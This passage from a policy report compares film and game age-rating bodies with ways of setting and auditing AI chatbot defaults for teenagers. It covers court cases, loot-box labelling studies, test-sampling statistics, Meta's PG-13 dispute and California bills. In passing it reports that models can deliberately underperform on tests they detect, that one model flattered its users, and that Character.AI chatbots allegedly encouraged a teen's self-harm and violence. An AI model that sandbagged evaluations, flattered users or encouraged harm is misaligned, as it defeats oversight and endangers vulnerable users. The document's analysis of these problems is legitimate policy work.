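Minnesota tried again in 2006, when rating boards were much better organized, with a law that would have fined anyone under 17 up to $25 for buying or renting a game the ESRB had rated Mature or Adults Only. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), a federal judge blocked the law for two separate reasons. The state had not shown that violent games harm children, which it had to do because games are protected speech, and it had improperly handed a public decision to a private body.

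The state's lawyers argued that the only problem in Kenosha had been the lack of clear standards. The judge disagreed, and added that Minnesota hadn't shown the ESRB's standards to be clear either. The state had described the ESRB's procedures in detail, but not what its raters learned in training or whether different panels would give the same game the same rating. The judge also objected that the ESRB had "no duty to answer to the public". A publisher could challenge a rating, but the public and the state could not.

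An appeals court upheld the order in 2008. Minnesota's statute book still included the law in 2012, with a note from the Office of the Revisor of Statutes that courts had found it unconstitutional and permanently barred its enforcement.

### How the ESRB helped defeat a California law

California avoided the problem of private ratings by writing its own definition of a violent game. A 2005 law banned the sale or rental of such games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). A state that restricts protected speech because of its content must show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest.

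California said its law helped parents control what their children played. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, answered that the ESRB's voluntary system already did much of that. He cited a 2009 report in which the Federal Trade Commission found the games industry better than the film and music industries at keeping adult products away from children. He said the remaining "modest gap" in parents' control could hardly give the state a compelling interest in filling it. He also found that the law went too far, because it applied to children whose parents didn't mind them buying violent games.

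Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, thought the gap was still serious because about 20% of under-17s could buy a Mature-rated game. Scalia replied that some gap is unavoidable. He cited a 2005 study suggesting that about 18% of retailers still sold alcohol to minors, although this had long been illegal.

The publishers set up the ESRB after senators threatened to legislate, and 17 years later its success helped them defeat a law. Their defense depended on outside evidence from the Federal Trade Commission, which had sent teenagers into shops to test the ratings. Without that evidence, the publishers would have had only their own claim that the ratings worked.

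Justice Samuel Alito voted to strike down the California law as too vague, but he warned the court against assuming that a new technology is basically the same as a familiar one. The majority had treated the player's control over the action as nothing new, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens next. An AI company would probably make the majority's argument about chatbots, and a state would probably respond with Alito's warning.

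### Lessons for a law that adopts a private AI standard

Suppose a state fined operators whose chatbots gave under-18s anything that a private AI standards body had classified as adult. The American cases suggest several ways such a law could fail.

If the body's criteria were secret or vague, courts could object as they did in Pennsylvania and Kenosha. Publishing the criteria would help, but the Minnesota judge also wanted evidence that different panels apply them consistently. Such evidence may be hard to produce for AI standards, since Zhang and colleagues' AI judges often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the Model Spec.

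A private body can also change its standard after a law has adopted it. When OpenAI turned one of its hard limits into a default in October 2026, any law requiring compliance with the current Model Spec would have become weaker without a legislative vote. A legislature could instead adopt one dated version, but it would have to keep updating the law as models changed.

An AI law could also easily repeat the Pennsylvania law's bad incentive. If a state's only measure were to punish developers for breaking their own published rules, developers would be safest publishing no rules, as most do now, or writing them too vaguely for anyone to prove a violation. A law that relies on behavior documents should therefore first require every large developer to have one.

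British law gives private ratings the kind of force that American courts refused to allow, so it may be a model for a better-designed law. Parliament set out what the BBFC must consider, a minister can choose a different body, companies can appeal, and courts can correct mistakes of law. A similar AI law could also let users appeal, which would address the Minnesota judge's objection that only publishers could. But these safeguards might not be enough in the United States, where courts struck down California's law even though it didn't rely on a private body.

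The American cases are limited precedents. The rulings against handing power to private raters came from lower courts, and the one in Kenosha was only preliminary. All concerned speech, so they would have less bearing on a law that adopted a private standard for how developers protect their models from theft. None decided whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. Even so, a legislature that borrows a private standard for what chatbots may tell teenagers should expect a challenge on the same grounds.

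### Self-rating and checks after release

Laws and gatekeepers depend on accurate ratings, but no rater looks at most digital games before they go on sale. The ratings come from developers' answers to the IARC questionnaire. For example, the same answers gave the mobile game *Guns of Glory* an Everyone 10+ in the United States and a PEGI 7 in Denmark.

The ESRB was already using a questionnaire of this kind in 2011 for games that consoles offered only as downloads. According to ESRB's *Rating Process* at the time, the publisher's answers determined the rating, but staff tested every such game soon after release. They corrected wrong ratings and, in egregious cases, removed the game from the store. No board could promise to test every release on a modern app store, since Google Play gains about 1,600 new apps a day, according to *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026).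 The boards now check a selection of games and respond to complaints.

Rating boards can also punish publishers. PEGI can fine a company up to €500,000, but its actual fines have been far smaller. In 2023, it fined Activision Blizzard and Plaion €5,000 each for not disclosing paid random items in *Diablo Immortal* and an edition of *Hunt: Showdown*. Both companies corrected their store listings at once. A €5,000 fine is too small to worry a large publisher, although the publicity may have cost more.

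These penalties would matter less if most publishers answered the questionnaire accurately. The legal researcher Leon Xiao tested whether they did so for loot boxes, using the label that the ESRB and PEGI introduced in April 2020. Loot boxes suit this test because whether a game sells them is less open to dispute than how violent it is.

In *Beneath the label*, Xiao (2023) began by comparing the two boards' decisions. Of the 66 games that both had rated and at least one had labeled, 40 (60.6%) had the label from only one board. This figure overstates how often the boards made mistakes, since most of the mismatches arose because PEGI invited publishers to add the label to games it had rated before April 2020 and the ESRB did not. Xiao then excluded those games and a few others whose mismatches had good explanations. Of the 31 that remained, five (16.1%) were treated differently because one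 board had made a mistake. Xiao attributed four of these mistakes to the ESRB and one to PEGI.

One of the ESRB's mistakes was leaving its loot-box label off *Genshin Impact* for more than two years. The game is among the world's highest-earning, and its players pay for random draws to get new characters. The ESRB told Xiao that its testing after release concentrated on content that could change a game's age rating, and the loot-box label could not change it.

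The results for mobile games were much worse. Xiao randomly sampled 100 popular games on Google Play that earlier research had found to contain loot boxes. Only 29 had the label. Xiao played each of the other 71 for up to an hour and found that all of them still sold loot boxes.

IARC replied that Google Play had introduced the label only in February 2022, so games rated earlier didn't need it. Xiao found this unconvincing because all 29 labeled games were also from before that date, and every unlabeled game had been updated since, which was a chance to ask its developer about loot boxes. Xiao also quickly found 11 unlabeled games released after February 2022. IARC answered that many of those had applied for their ratings before then, a claim outsiders can't check.

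IARC agreed to label 79 of the 84 games that Xiao reported. It said the other five didn't need the label, though Xiao thought at least three of them clearly did. It would not look for other old games with the same problem. *Castle Clash* had 15 separate versions on Google Play, and only the version that Xiao had reported got the label.

IARC's reply is a fair defense against the charge of rule-breaking, because the rule didn't apply to the older games. But a parent who saw no label couldn't tell that the game was too old to need one. When Parliament made video ratings compulsory, it gave companies a deadline for videos already on sale, whereas IARC set no deadline for older games. The 71% figure comes from popular games already known to contain loot boxes, so it doesn't show how often developers misreport other content, such as violence.

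PEGI was more open to the criticism than the ESRB or IARC, whose replies came from one person who headed both. PEGI admitted that there was no simple way to deal with the size of Google Play and promised to recheck older games when publishers resubmit them. Loot boxes now affect a game's PEGI rating, so an undisclosed one could leave a game rated 3 or 7 when it should be rated 16. In 2023, it would have meant only a missing line of text.

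Earlier research that Xiao cites suggests that a legal duty can improve disclosure. Apple required games on its store to publish the odds of winning each item in a loot box. Among the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in Britain, 64% of those with loot boxes published the odds, compared with 95.6% in mainland China, where the law required it. Other differences between the countries could explain part of that gap. But a law that nobody enforces may achieve little, since Xiao also found that many companies ignored Belgium's ban on loot boxes.

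### Audited self-rating at the BBFC

Netflix and Prime Video also rate their own content under arrangements with the BBFC, but with closer supervision. A small developer may fill in the IARC questionnaire once and never hear from a rater, whereas Prime Video's staff rate films regularly and know that the BBFC audits their decisions. Prime Video also has more to lose from a bad audit than a developer with one game.

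This works partly because there are few streaming platforms to supervise, whereas app stores deal with huge numbers of developers. AI is closer to streaming in this respect, since a handful of companies develop the most widely used models. An outside body could realistically train and audit the staff who test those models, but it could not do the same for every operator that builds a product on them.

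The BBFC did the rating for HBO Max, using its AI tool to mark scenes for officers to judge. The BBFC says the agreement is a first step and that the platform will later rate new releases itself.

Dividing the work this way preserves the officers' judgment about context, but the tool can still miss things. An officer can easily dismiss a false alarm about a nude statue, but may never watch a brief suicide scene that the tool overlooks. A board that relies on such a tool should therefore have people watch some titles in full, and should publish how often they find something the tool missed. An AI developer that uses one model to check another's answers has the same problem and could run the same test.

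### The age ratings chatbots already have

Chatbot apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already carry age ratings in app stores, and they get them in the same way as other apps. Developers largely produce these ratings themselves by filling in a questionnaire. Google Play uses the IARC questionnaire, while Apple has its own, which covers whether and how often an app contains things like violence, sexual content or mature themes.

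Google Play and Apple's store can give families different age ratings for the same game. Denipitiyage and colleagues found that in Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* was rated R18+ on Google Play because of simulated gambling and in-game purchases, but only 15+ on Apple's store, whose reasons included sexual content, alcohol and tobacco.

App ratings also have more force than the advice on a film poster, because a parent can set a phone to block every app rated above a chosen age. If an app's rating is too low, the phone allows it without the parent noticing.

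*Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026) describes a lawsuit that a Texas mother filed against Character.AI in December 2024 on behalf of her 17-year-old son, J.F. According to the complaint, his parents had set Apple's controls to block any app rated above 12+, but Character.AI was rated 12+, so he was able to download it at 15 without their knowledge. The complaint also alleges that its chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a justified response to their limits on his phone use.

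These are allegations, and a stricter rating might not have prevented the harm, since teenagers can often get around parental controls. But J.F.'s parents had chosen an age limit and relied on the label, as rating boards ask parents to do.

Apple has since replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and added questions on subjects such as medical information and whether an app has parental controls. A parent can now allow apps rated 13+ while blocking those rated 16+. The accuracy of the ratings still depends on the developer's answers, and a chatbot developer has to estimate what millions of users will get it to write, rather than count the violent scenes in a finished game.

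PEGI faced a similar difficulty with *Roblox*, where users make most of the games. In September 2022 it replaced the platform's PEGI 7 rating with a "Parental Guidance" label, which it normally uses for apps with broad, changing content, such as Netflix and Spotify. That label would fit a general chatbot better than any single age rating, but parents still have to find out what their child is likely to encounter.

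## Where the comparison breaks down for general-purpose AI

The biggest difference between rating a film and setting an AI default is that nobody can list a general-purpose AI system's outputs in advance. People can put such a system, like the model behind ChatGPT, to almost any task, and its answers don't exist until somebody asks for them. PEGI gave up on a single age for *Roblox*, but its raters could at least open the games there, because users had already made them. There are several other differences, and some matter less than they first appear.

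### No finished work to watch

Laws on age checks already face this difficulty. More than 20 American states require checks on websites where a large share of the content, typically a third or more, is pornographic. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (CSMaP, New York University, 2025) explains that a chatbot has no inventory of content before people use it, so that share can't be calculated. Nobody can screen its answers in advance either, since they depend on the request and partly on chance.

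A rating board doesn't always need to see the whole work. The ESRB's raters judge a boxed game from the publisher's video of its most extreme content. This works because the publisher built every scene and knows which is the most extreme. An AI developer doesn't know its model's worst answer until someone, possibly a 14-year-old, prompts the model to give it.

A film also stays as it was when CARA rated it, whereas developers update their models often. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only days. Games change after release too, and ESRB rules require publishers to submit downloadable content that goes beyond the original rating. But a new level usually doesn't change the older ones, while retraining a model can change any of its answers. Developers can partly make up for this by testing every new version overnight on the same 10,000 requests, while no board could rewatch its whole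 catalogue that often.

### How many clean tests would be enough

Testing is the obvious substitute for watching the whole film, so it matters how much a clean test proves. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a chatbot gives sexual content to users who have stated their age as 13. The tester draws n of their conversations at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

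(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Random trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
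| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A service that handles a billion conversations a week could pass that test and still have up to a thousand failures a week, though the true number could be ten or zero. Lowering that upper limit to one failure a week would take three billion clean trials, the same figure that *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives for certifying a computer program to that standard by sampling alone.

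Reading three million conversations at a minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year. A large developer could afford that once, but hardly for every kind of failure and every update. It would have to use a model as the grader, and the model would make mistakes. If it catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good answers, people still have to read 30,000 conversations.

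The formula holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one request may reveal little more than the original. Prompts that adults wrote in an office may leave out what lonely teenagers type at night, and an average over all users can hide a much higher rate among the few in crisis. The model must also behave during the test as it does in real use, and it must not change afterward. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect.

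Kaur also calculates what existing tests can establish. AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, is big enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%, which takes 299 prompts without a failure, but it is much less useful for rarer failures. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time, and one that fails half as often would do so about 77% of the time, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart.

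Skilled testers can do better than random sampling. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a testing method gets a harmful answer 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is safe. If that method fails once to get a harmful answer, the result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts that produce no harmful answers. It is difficult, however, to establish that a method has those success rates.

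*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a different way to predict failures when a model will receive far more requests than anyone can test. The method estimates how likely each request is to produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did, so a request with a one-in-10,000 chance can serve as a warning even if the model happened to answer it well. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows, and the paper uses this pattern to forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many requests as were tested. If the method worked equally well on a chatbot for teenagers, a test of a million requests could provide useful evidence about a billion. The tester would still have to choose requests like those teenagers make.

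Many of the defaults people argue about don't need extensive testing. A model that makes a soldier's death too bloody once in 200 attempts does little harm, and 600 trials without a failure are enough to rule out a higher rate. Lack of evidence is a serious problem when failures are rare but severe, such as encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Film boards have little experience with failures of this kind, because every viewer sees the same film the raters saw.

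### Four more differences

A rating labels a film, whereas a default determines what the model writes. Ratings can still affect content indirectly, since companies sometimes cut a film or game to get a milder rating, as Rockstar did with *Manhunt 2*. A developer could also make a default work more like a rating by having the model mention it when it matters. After writing a restrained battle scene, for instance, the model could tell a novelist that a more graphic version is available. Users would soon tire of seeing this after every story, so it would make sense only for the most disputed defaults.

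Boards mainly ask what suits children, but AI defaults cover much more:

- **Medical advice:** someone who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous may be a worried parent or a person considering suicide, and both may type the same words.
- **Politics:** a model needs some policy on whether to give its own opinion about abortion, to adults as much as to teenagers.
- **Privacy:** a request for a stranger's home address affects somebody who isn't in the conversation.
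- **Actions:** an assistant that buys a nonrefundable ticket without asking has cost its user money, whereas a film can only show somebody losing money.

An age scale would not help much with these cases. Developers could still borrow some of the boards' procedures without relying on their knowledge of children. Daniels and Sabin devised their conditions for decisions about medical treatment, and publishing reasons and hearing appeals make as much sense for a default on drug doses as for one on gore. The case is weaker for a panel of parents, who have no special knowledge of overdoses, or for a survey of majority opinion, which can't show what would keep a suicidal person safe.

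A rating board is also separate from the company that made the film or game, even if the industry owns the board, whereas an AI developer sets the default, trains the model and judges the result. This is the easiest difference to remove, because the technology doesn't prevent outsiders from checking a developer's judgment. The boards don't always maintain this separation either, since Netflix rates its own British catalogue, though to the BBFC's guidelines.

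Finally, a viewer who dislikes one film can pick another, while most chatbot users rely on models from a few companies. An overcautious default in a popular model can affect millions of stories, many by people who never notice it. But chatbot users, unlike filmgoers, can ask for the same scene again with more blood. Techdirt's *Meta Caves To The MPAA Over Instagram's Use Of 'PG-13'* favors defaults that families can customize, on the grounds that no company should set one threshold for teenagers in Kansas, Berlin and Lagos.

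Customizable defaults work well for adults, but not where users can't change the setting, as with hard limits and much of a teenager's version. A 15-year-old who can't get into an R-rated film can see a milder one at the same cinema, but an AI user who can't change a setting can only leave the service. CSMaP warns that restrictions may push children toward foreign services or models they run themselves, which may have fewer protections.

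### Games as a halfway case

Games are also somewhat unpredictable. Players control the action, so two people can finish the same game having seen different things. This is one reason the ESRB's raters don't play games through. The other is that it would take too long, since many games last 50 hours or more and at least three people would have to play each of the hundreds of boxed games the board rates every year. Still, the publisher made all the pieces that players combine, so it can usually list them.

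Game publishers also can't list everything players will encounter once players can talk to each other. The ESRB has long dealt with this by rating what the publisher made and warning buyers about the rest. In an old leaflet, the ESRB explains that online games with chat or player-made maps carry the notice "Game Experience May Change During Online Play" because the board hasn't rated what players create. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Guide*, the "interactive elements" listed beside a rating, such as a note that players can interact, don't affect the rating, so a game could let strangers say anything to a child and still be rated E for Everyone.

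PEGI now goes further. Its labels and content descriptors had changed little in 23 years, according to the notes of a June 2026 meeting published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union site. That month it added four groups of questions about how a game treats its players. The law firm Bird & Bird lists the minimum ratings that follow from the answers:

| Feature of the game | Minimum PEGI rating |
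|---|---|
| Rewards for returning, such as daily quests or login streaks | 7 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off until a parent turns it on |
| Loss of content or progress for staying away | 12 |
| Paid random items | 16, with 18 possible for social casino games |
| Unrestricted chat with no way to block or report other players | 18 |
| Blockchain items, such as NFTs, that players need and can trade | 18 |

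Parental controls can lower the minimum age rating for limited offers by one category, but only if they block spending by default. Bird & Bird mention no similar reduction for paid random items. A new version of the IARC questionnaire is gradually bringing the criteria to the online stores that use it. In its presentation, PEGI listed a broader move toward having features off by default as one of the next things to consider.

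PEGI rates whether a game lets players block and report strangers, but it still doesn't rate what strangers say to each other. An administrator can check for blocking and reporting tools without reading any chat.

### Would rating features work for chatbots?

For some risks, rating features would avoid the testing problem. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether a chatbot app messages users who have been away for two days, and the answer would hold until the next update. Such messages resemble the login streaks that PEGI now rates. A board could also check whether the app offers romantic characters, remembers earlier conversations, sells extras, lets parents set a time limit, or can spend the user's money.

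Boards could use these criteria to reward good defaults. For instance, a board might rate an app 16 if it messages absent users, but 12 if the messages stay off until a parent allows them. Bird & Bird already advises game studios to build in protections from the start, partly because this can keep the rating down.

But a list of features would miss much of what parents worry about. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,078 Reddit posts and 2,468 character descriptions from Character.AI, where users describe a character and a model plays the part. Some users complained that characters turned romantic or sexual without prompting, even in role play about parents and children, though complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Reddit posters aren't a representative sample of users, so the study doesn't show how often characters do this.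 It does show that a character's description is an unreliable guide to its behavior, since a label identifying a character as a father would not have warned of romantic or sexual content.

Kieserman and colleagues suggest starting with tags and trigger warnings like those on fan-fiction sites. They add that somebody will probably also have to audit what the chatbots write, because nobody can review a scene before the model and the user have written it. The update that made OpenAI's model flatter users is an even clearer example of the problem, since a model can start endorsing its users' worst impulses without any change to the app's features.

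A game may also have a safety feature that doesn't work. Under the criteria as Bird & Bird describe them, a report button could keep a game from being rated 18 even if nobody reads the reports. A board for chatbots would therefore do best to rate features that are themselves risks, such as spending, contact with strangers and pressure to return. It would need to test the model's responses separately.

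Governments can also require features instead of rating them. In August 2026 Meta settled a lawsuit by 29 American states over children's addiction to social media. Futurism's *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, limit minors to two hours a day, block their feeds at night and restrict access during school hours. The two-hour limit lasts for up to five years, but if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar rules, it falls to one hour and lasts for ten years.

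That last condition reflects a problem AI developers would share, because a company that restricts teenagers more than its rivals do may lose those users. A rating board eases the problem by applying the same criteria to every company. It also leaves more of the decision to parents, whereas Meta and the states negotiated the time limit in the settlement.

### Meta, the film industry and "PG-13"

Meta had earlier tried to reassure parents by using a film rating. On October 14, 2025, it announced that Instagram accounts for under-18s would be "guided by" PG-13 by default, and that teenagers would need a parent's permission to opt out. The announcement also covered Meta's AIs, which should avoid age-inappropriate responses that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie" (Ortutay, *Instagram says it will limit teens to PG-13 content by default*).

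Three days later, Instagram's head and Meta's chief AI officer explained in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* how this fitted with their plans for AI characters, invented personalities that users can chat with (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to block particular characters or turn off one-to-one chats with all of them. Teenagers were already limited to certain characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

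The Motion Picture Association objected on the day of the first announcement, saying that Meta hadn't contacted it. On October 28 it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of 'PG-13 ratings'* (Ortutay, 2025) reports that the association told Meta to dissociate both its teen accounts and its "AI tools" from the rating system. In December Meta changed its wording from "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+".

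The Motion Picture Association and Meta settled on March 31, 2026, after months of negotiation and with a mediator's help, according to *How Instagram's 'PG-13' Branding for Teens Unraveled* (2026) by Finnegan, the association's law firm. Meta agreed to refer to PG-13 much less often and to add a disclaimer that the association isn't rating anything on Instagram or endorsing its settings, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026).

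The association mainly argued that Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be" guided by PG-13, because the association's raters watch a whole film and judge it in context, while Meta relies heavily on automated systems. PetaPixel's *Motion Picture Association Issues Cease and Desist to Meta* (2025) reports that the association also contrasted the scale of the two tasks. It rates about 500 films a year, while people post millions and potentially billions of images and videos to Instagram each day.

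These are good reasons for Meta not to imply that a post or a chatbot's answer has earned a PG-13. They don't rule out using the standard as a guide without a panel, since CARA publishes its rules and anyone can try to apply them. Netflix's staff apply the BBFC's guidelines without a BBFC panel watching each title, but they do so under an agreement with the board. Meta had no such agreement with the association.

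The association also feared for its reputation. Its lawyer argued in Finnegan's *Motion Picture Trade Group Pans Instagram's Use of "PG-13"* (2025) that any dissatisfaction with Meta's system would "inevitably" make the public question film ratings. Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's raters would assess Instagram. It defended its wording in TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using 'PG-13'* as nominative fair use, the legal doctrine that lets a company use another's trademark to refer to the owner's product. Because the two sides settled, no court ruled on that defense.

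The worry was reasonable, though "inevitably" is too strong. The BBFC's research on Netflix suggests that a board's name can lend credibility to another company's decisions. Techdirt calls the dispute silly because nobody imagined a panel of parents rating influencers' videos, but parents could still be misled if they merely assumed that somebody had checked the content about as carefully as CARA checks a film.

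The PG-13 standard also doesn't transfer well. CARA's rules on the F-word and persistent violence apply to a film as a whole. A feed or conversation has no fixed end, so it is unclear whether the single permitted F-word would apply per post, per day or per user. The rating warns parents that some material may be unsuitable for children under 13, but it doesn't guarantee that everything in the film suits every 13-year-old.

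The standard fits AI characters worst of all. A declaration of love between two teenagers would be acceptable in a PG-13 film. When a chatbot says the same words to a 14-year-old user, the user becomes a participant in the romance. A test of what would feel out of place in a film doesn't account for that difference. Meta therefore needed its separate rule keeping romance out of teenagers' chats with AI characters, which has no counterpart in CARA's system.

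*Instagram's Borrowed Credibility*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that Meta wanted the trust that film ratings enjoy without the features that the group says support it: public criteria, appeals and independence from the company being judged. The criticism of Meta is largely fair, but the group is too generous to CARA. It says filmmakers "frequently" contest ratings before an independent appeals board, whereas appeals are rare and go to a board drawn mostly from the industry.

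In some ways Meta consulted parents more than CARA does. Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (2025) reports that thousands of parents supplied more than three million ratings of real posts, which Meta used to refine its guidelines. Meta was also testing a way for parents to flag posts that teenagers shouldn't see and learn what it decided, and CARA's appeals procedure offers parents nothing similar.

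Meta's evidence that its filters work is weaker. When it asked British and American parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, fewer than 2% of the posts were considered inappropriate by most parents. A post that 40% of parents objected to would not count toward that figure. At just under 2%, a teenager who looked at 200 recommended posts in a day could see three that most parents would reject. The figure also covers only posts, so it doesn't measure what Meta's chatbots say in private.

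The settlement changed Meta's wording but not its filters. Meta said it had reviewed its policies against film-rating criteria and applied them to teen accounts by default, and that this was "not changing". When it announced the same approach for Asia and the Pacific in May 2026, it still described the criteria as "an independent standard that parents are familiar with" (Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts in APAC Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings* (2026)).

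Meta's AI characters changed more, for other reasons. In January 2026 the company announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to them worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls. Its general assistant stayed available. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, reports that in October Meta extended its oversight tools to the separate Meta AI app, after adding them for AI features in its other apps in April. Parents who turn on supervision can see which topics a teenager raised over the past seven days, but not the conversations. Teenagers start on the "13+" setting, and parents can switch them to the stricter "Limited Content" setting. The new name "13+" avoids the film industry's trademark, but parents still learn little from it about what the assistant will say to a 13-year-old.

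## Proposals for an AI rating or standards body, tested on three cases

A label like "13+" would tell parents more if a body outside the company defined it and checked the assistant against that definition. Proposals for such a body range from a voluntary council to a state board. None has yet produced a working system, but they can be judged by how the proposed bodies would handle everyday chatbot requests.

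### A voluntary system modeled on film ratings

An opinion article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes copying the American film rating system. Developers who wanted a rating would submit their models to an independent evaluator, who would test them against public criteria. The labels would mostly describe uses instead of ages, such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". State attorneys general would sue companies that misrepresented their ratings, under existing laws against deceptive business practices, and could also monitor the rating body.

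The body would be governed by a council drawn from large and small developers, state regulators, consumer groups, universities and civil society. Members would serve staggered terms so that nobody became entrenched. The article's precedent is the Forest Stewardship Council, which divides votes among industry, environmental and community chambers and requires all three to agree. This structure would protect against capture better than CARA's, in which the heads of two trade associations choose the chair. But if developers had their own chamber, they could block any criterion they disliked. The plan also reserves no seat for parents.

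The article mainly argues that state laws will conflict. Two states might both require AI companions for children to be factually accurate but disagree about the right answer to a child's question about sexual identity, faith or politics. A small company would struggle to maintain a version for each state. Film studios had the same trouble with local censors. But a national AI body would face the same disagreements as the states, because it would have to decide what is true about faith or politics, which CARA never had to do.

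The "child-safe" label would also be a stronger assurance than any film rating. It implies that parents needn't worry, while a PG-13 rating means that a film may not suit younger children. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and the developer may change the model a week later. A label giving the test date and the failure rate the test could rule out would be more accurate, though less reassuring.

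ProMarket expects a rating to reduce a developer's legal liability. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law written for three consumer and child-safety groups, takes nearly the opposite approach. It has no rating body and would make companies liable for any injury their chatbots caused to users of any age, even if the companies had taken all reasonable care. Companies would also have to assess their chatbots every month, using measures chosen by the attorney general or another official.

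Under that law, a good rating would be no defense, so developers would have a reason to keep looking for failures after being rated. They might also make their models refuse many more requests, because nobody is likely to sue over a story that a model declined to write.

### California's proposed board and what replaced it

In February 2025 Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, a bill to create a public standards board for AI products that children use. The bill, the California Legislature's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), would have given the board nine members, five appointed by the governor, two by the speaker of the Assembly and two by a Senate committee. Most seats were for academics and for experts in technology, ethics or education. One was for civil society, and none was reserved for a parent. Members could have no financial interest in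 a company the board regulated.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025) describes the bill as modeled on the European Union's AI Act. The board it proposed would have worked much like PEGI. It would have written the criteria, and developers would have assessed their own products against them and submitted the results. The bill set four levels of risk: low, moderate, high and prohibited. Companion chatbots likely to make a child emotionally attached were in the prohibited level, so developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-18s from using them.

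Each product would have needed a public label stating its purpose, risk level and possible harms, and an independent auditor would have checked it. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 for each violation, and families could have sued over actual harm. Anyone could have reported an incident to the board, but the bill had no procedure for appealing a product's classification.

Legislators soon loosened the rules on membership. The April version, in AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025), gave the technologist's seat to an AI developer or a representative of an AI company. Under a new clause, working for such a company didn't by itself compromise a member's independence. The bill still banned financial interests, so it is unclear how an employee of a regulated company could have qualified. By September the bill had become a set of limits on companion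 chatbots, and the summary in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) doesn't mention a board.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AB 1064 in October 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), the bill would have stopped companies from offering minors a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Testing cannot show that a general-purpose model is incapable of something, so a cautious company might have shut minors out altogether. Industry groups also objected on constitutional grounds. CCIA's *Floor Alert on CA AB 1064* (2025) compared the bill to California's law on violent games, which the Supreme Court had struck down.

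The bill's sponsor, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed the vetoed bill, also proposed one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The two merged their measures in January 2026. The joint version required independent audits but left out several parts of Common Sense Media's original. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that it dropped the provision letting families sue. CalMatters (2026) reports that it also dropped bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Child-safety and civil society groups criticized both the measure and the attempt to bypass the legislature, and the sponsors dropped the measure.

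Even some opponents of regulation preferred that the legislature handle the issue. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the next bill, SB 1119, unless legislators amended it, but praised them for keeping the subject where everyone affected could take part. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him advice about suicide.

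In SB 1119, the legislature set several defaults itself rather than creating a board. According to Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a minor's account must start with notifications off and with limits on time and on what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of output, including sexually explicit material, romantic role play and excessive flattery. They must also assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot.

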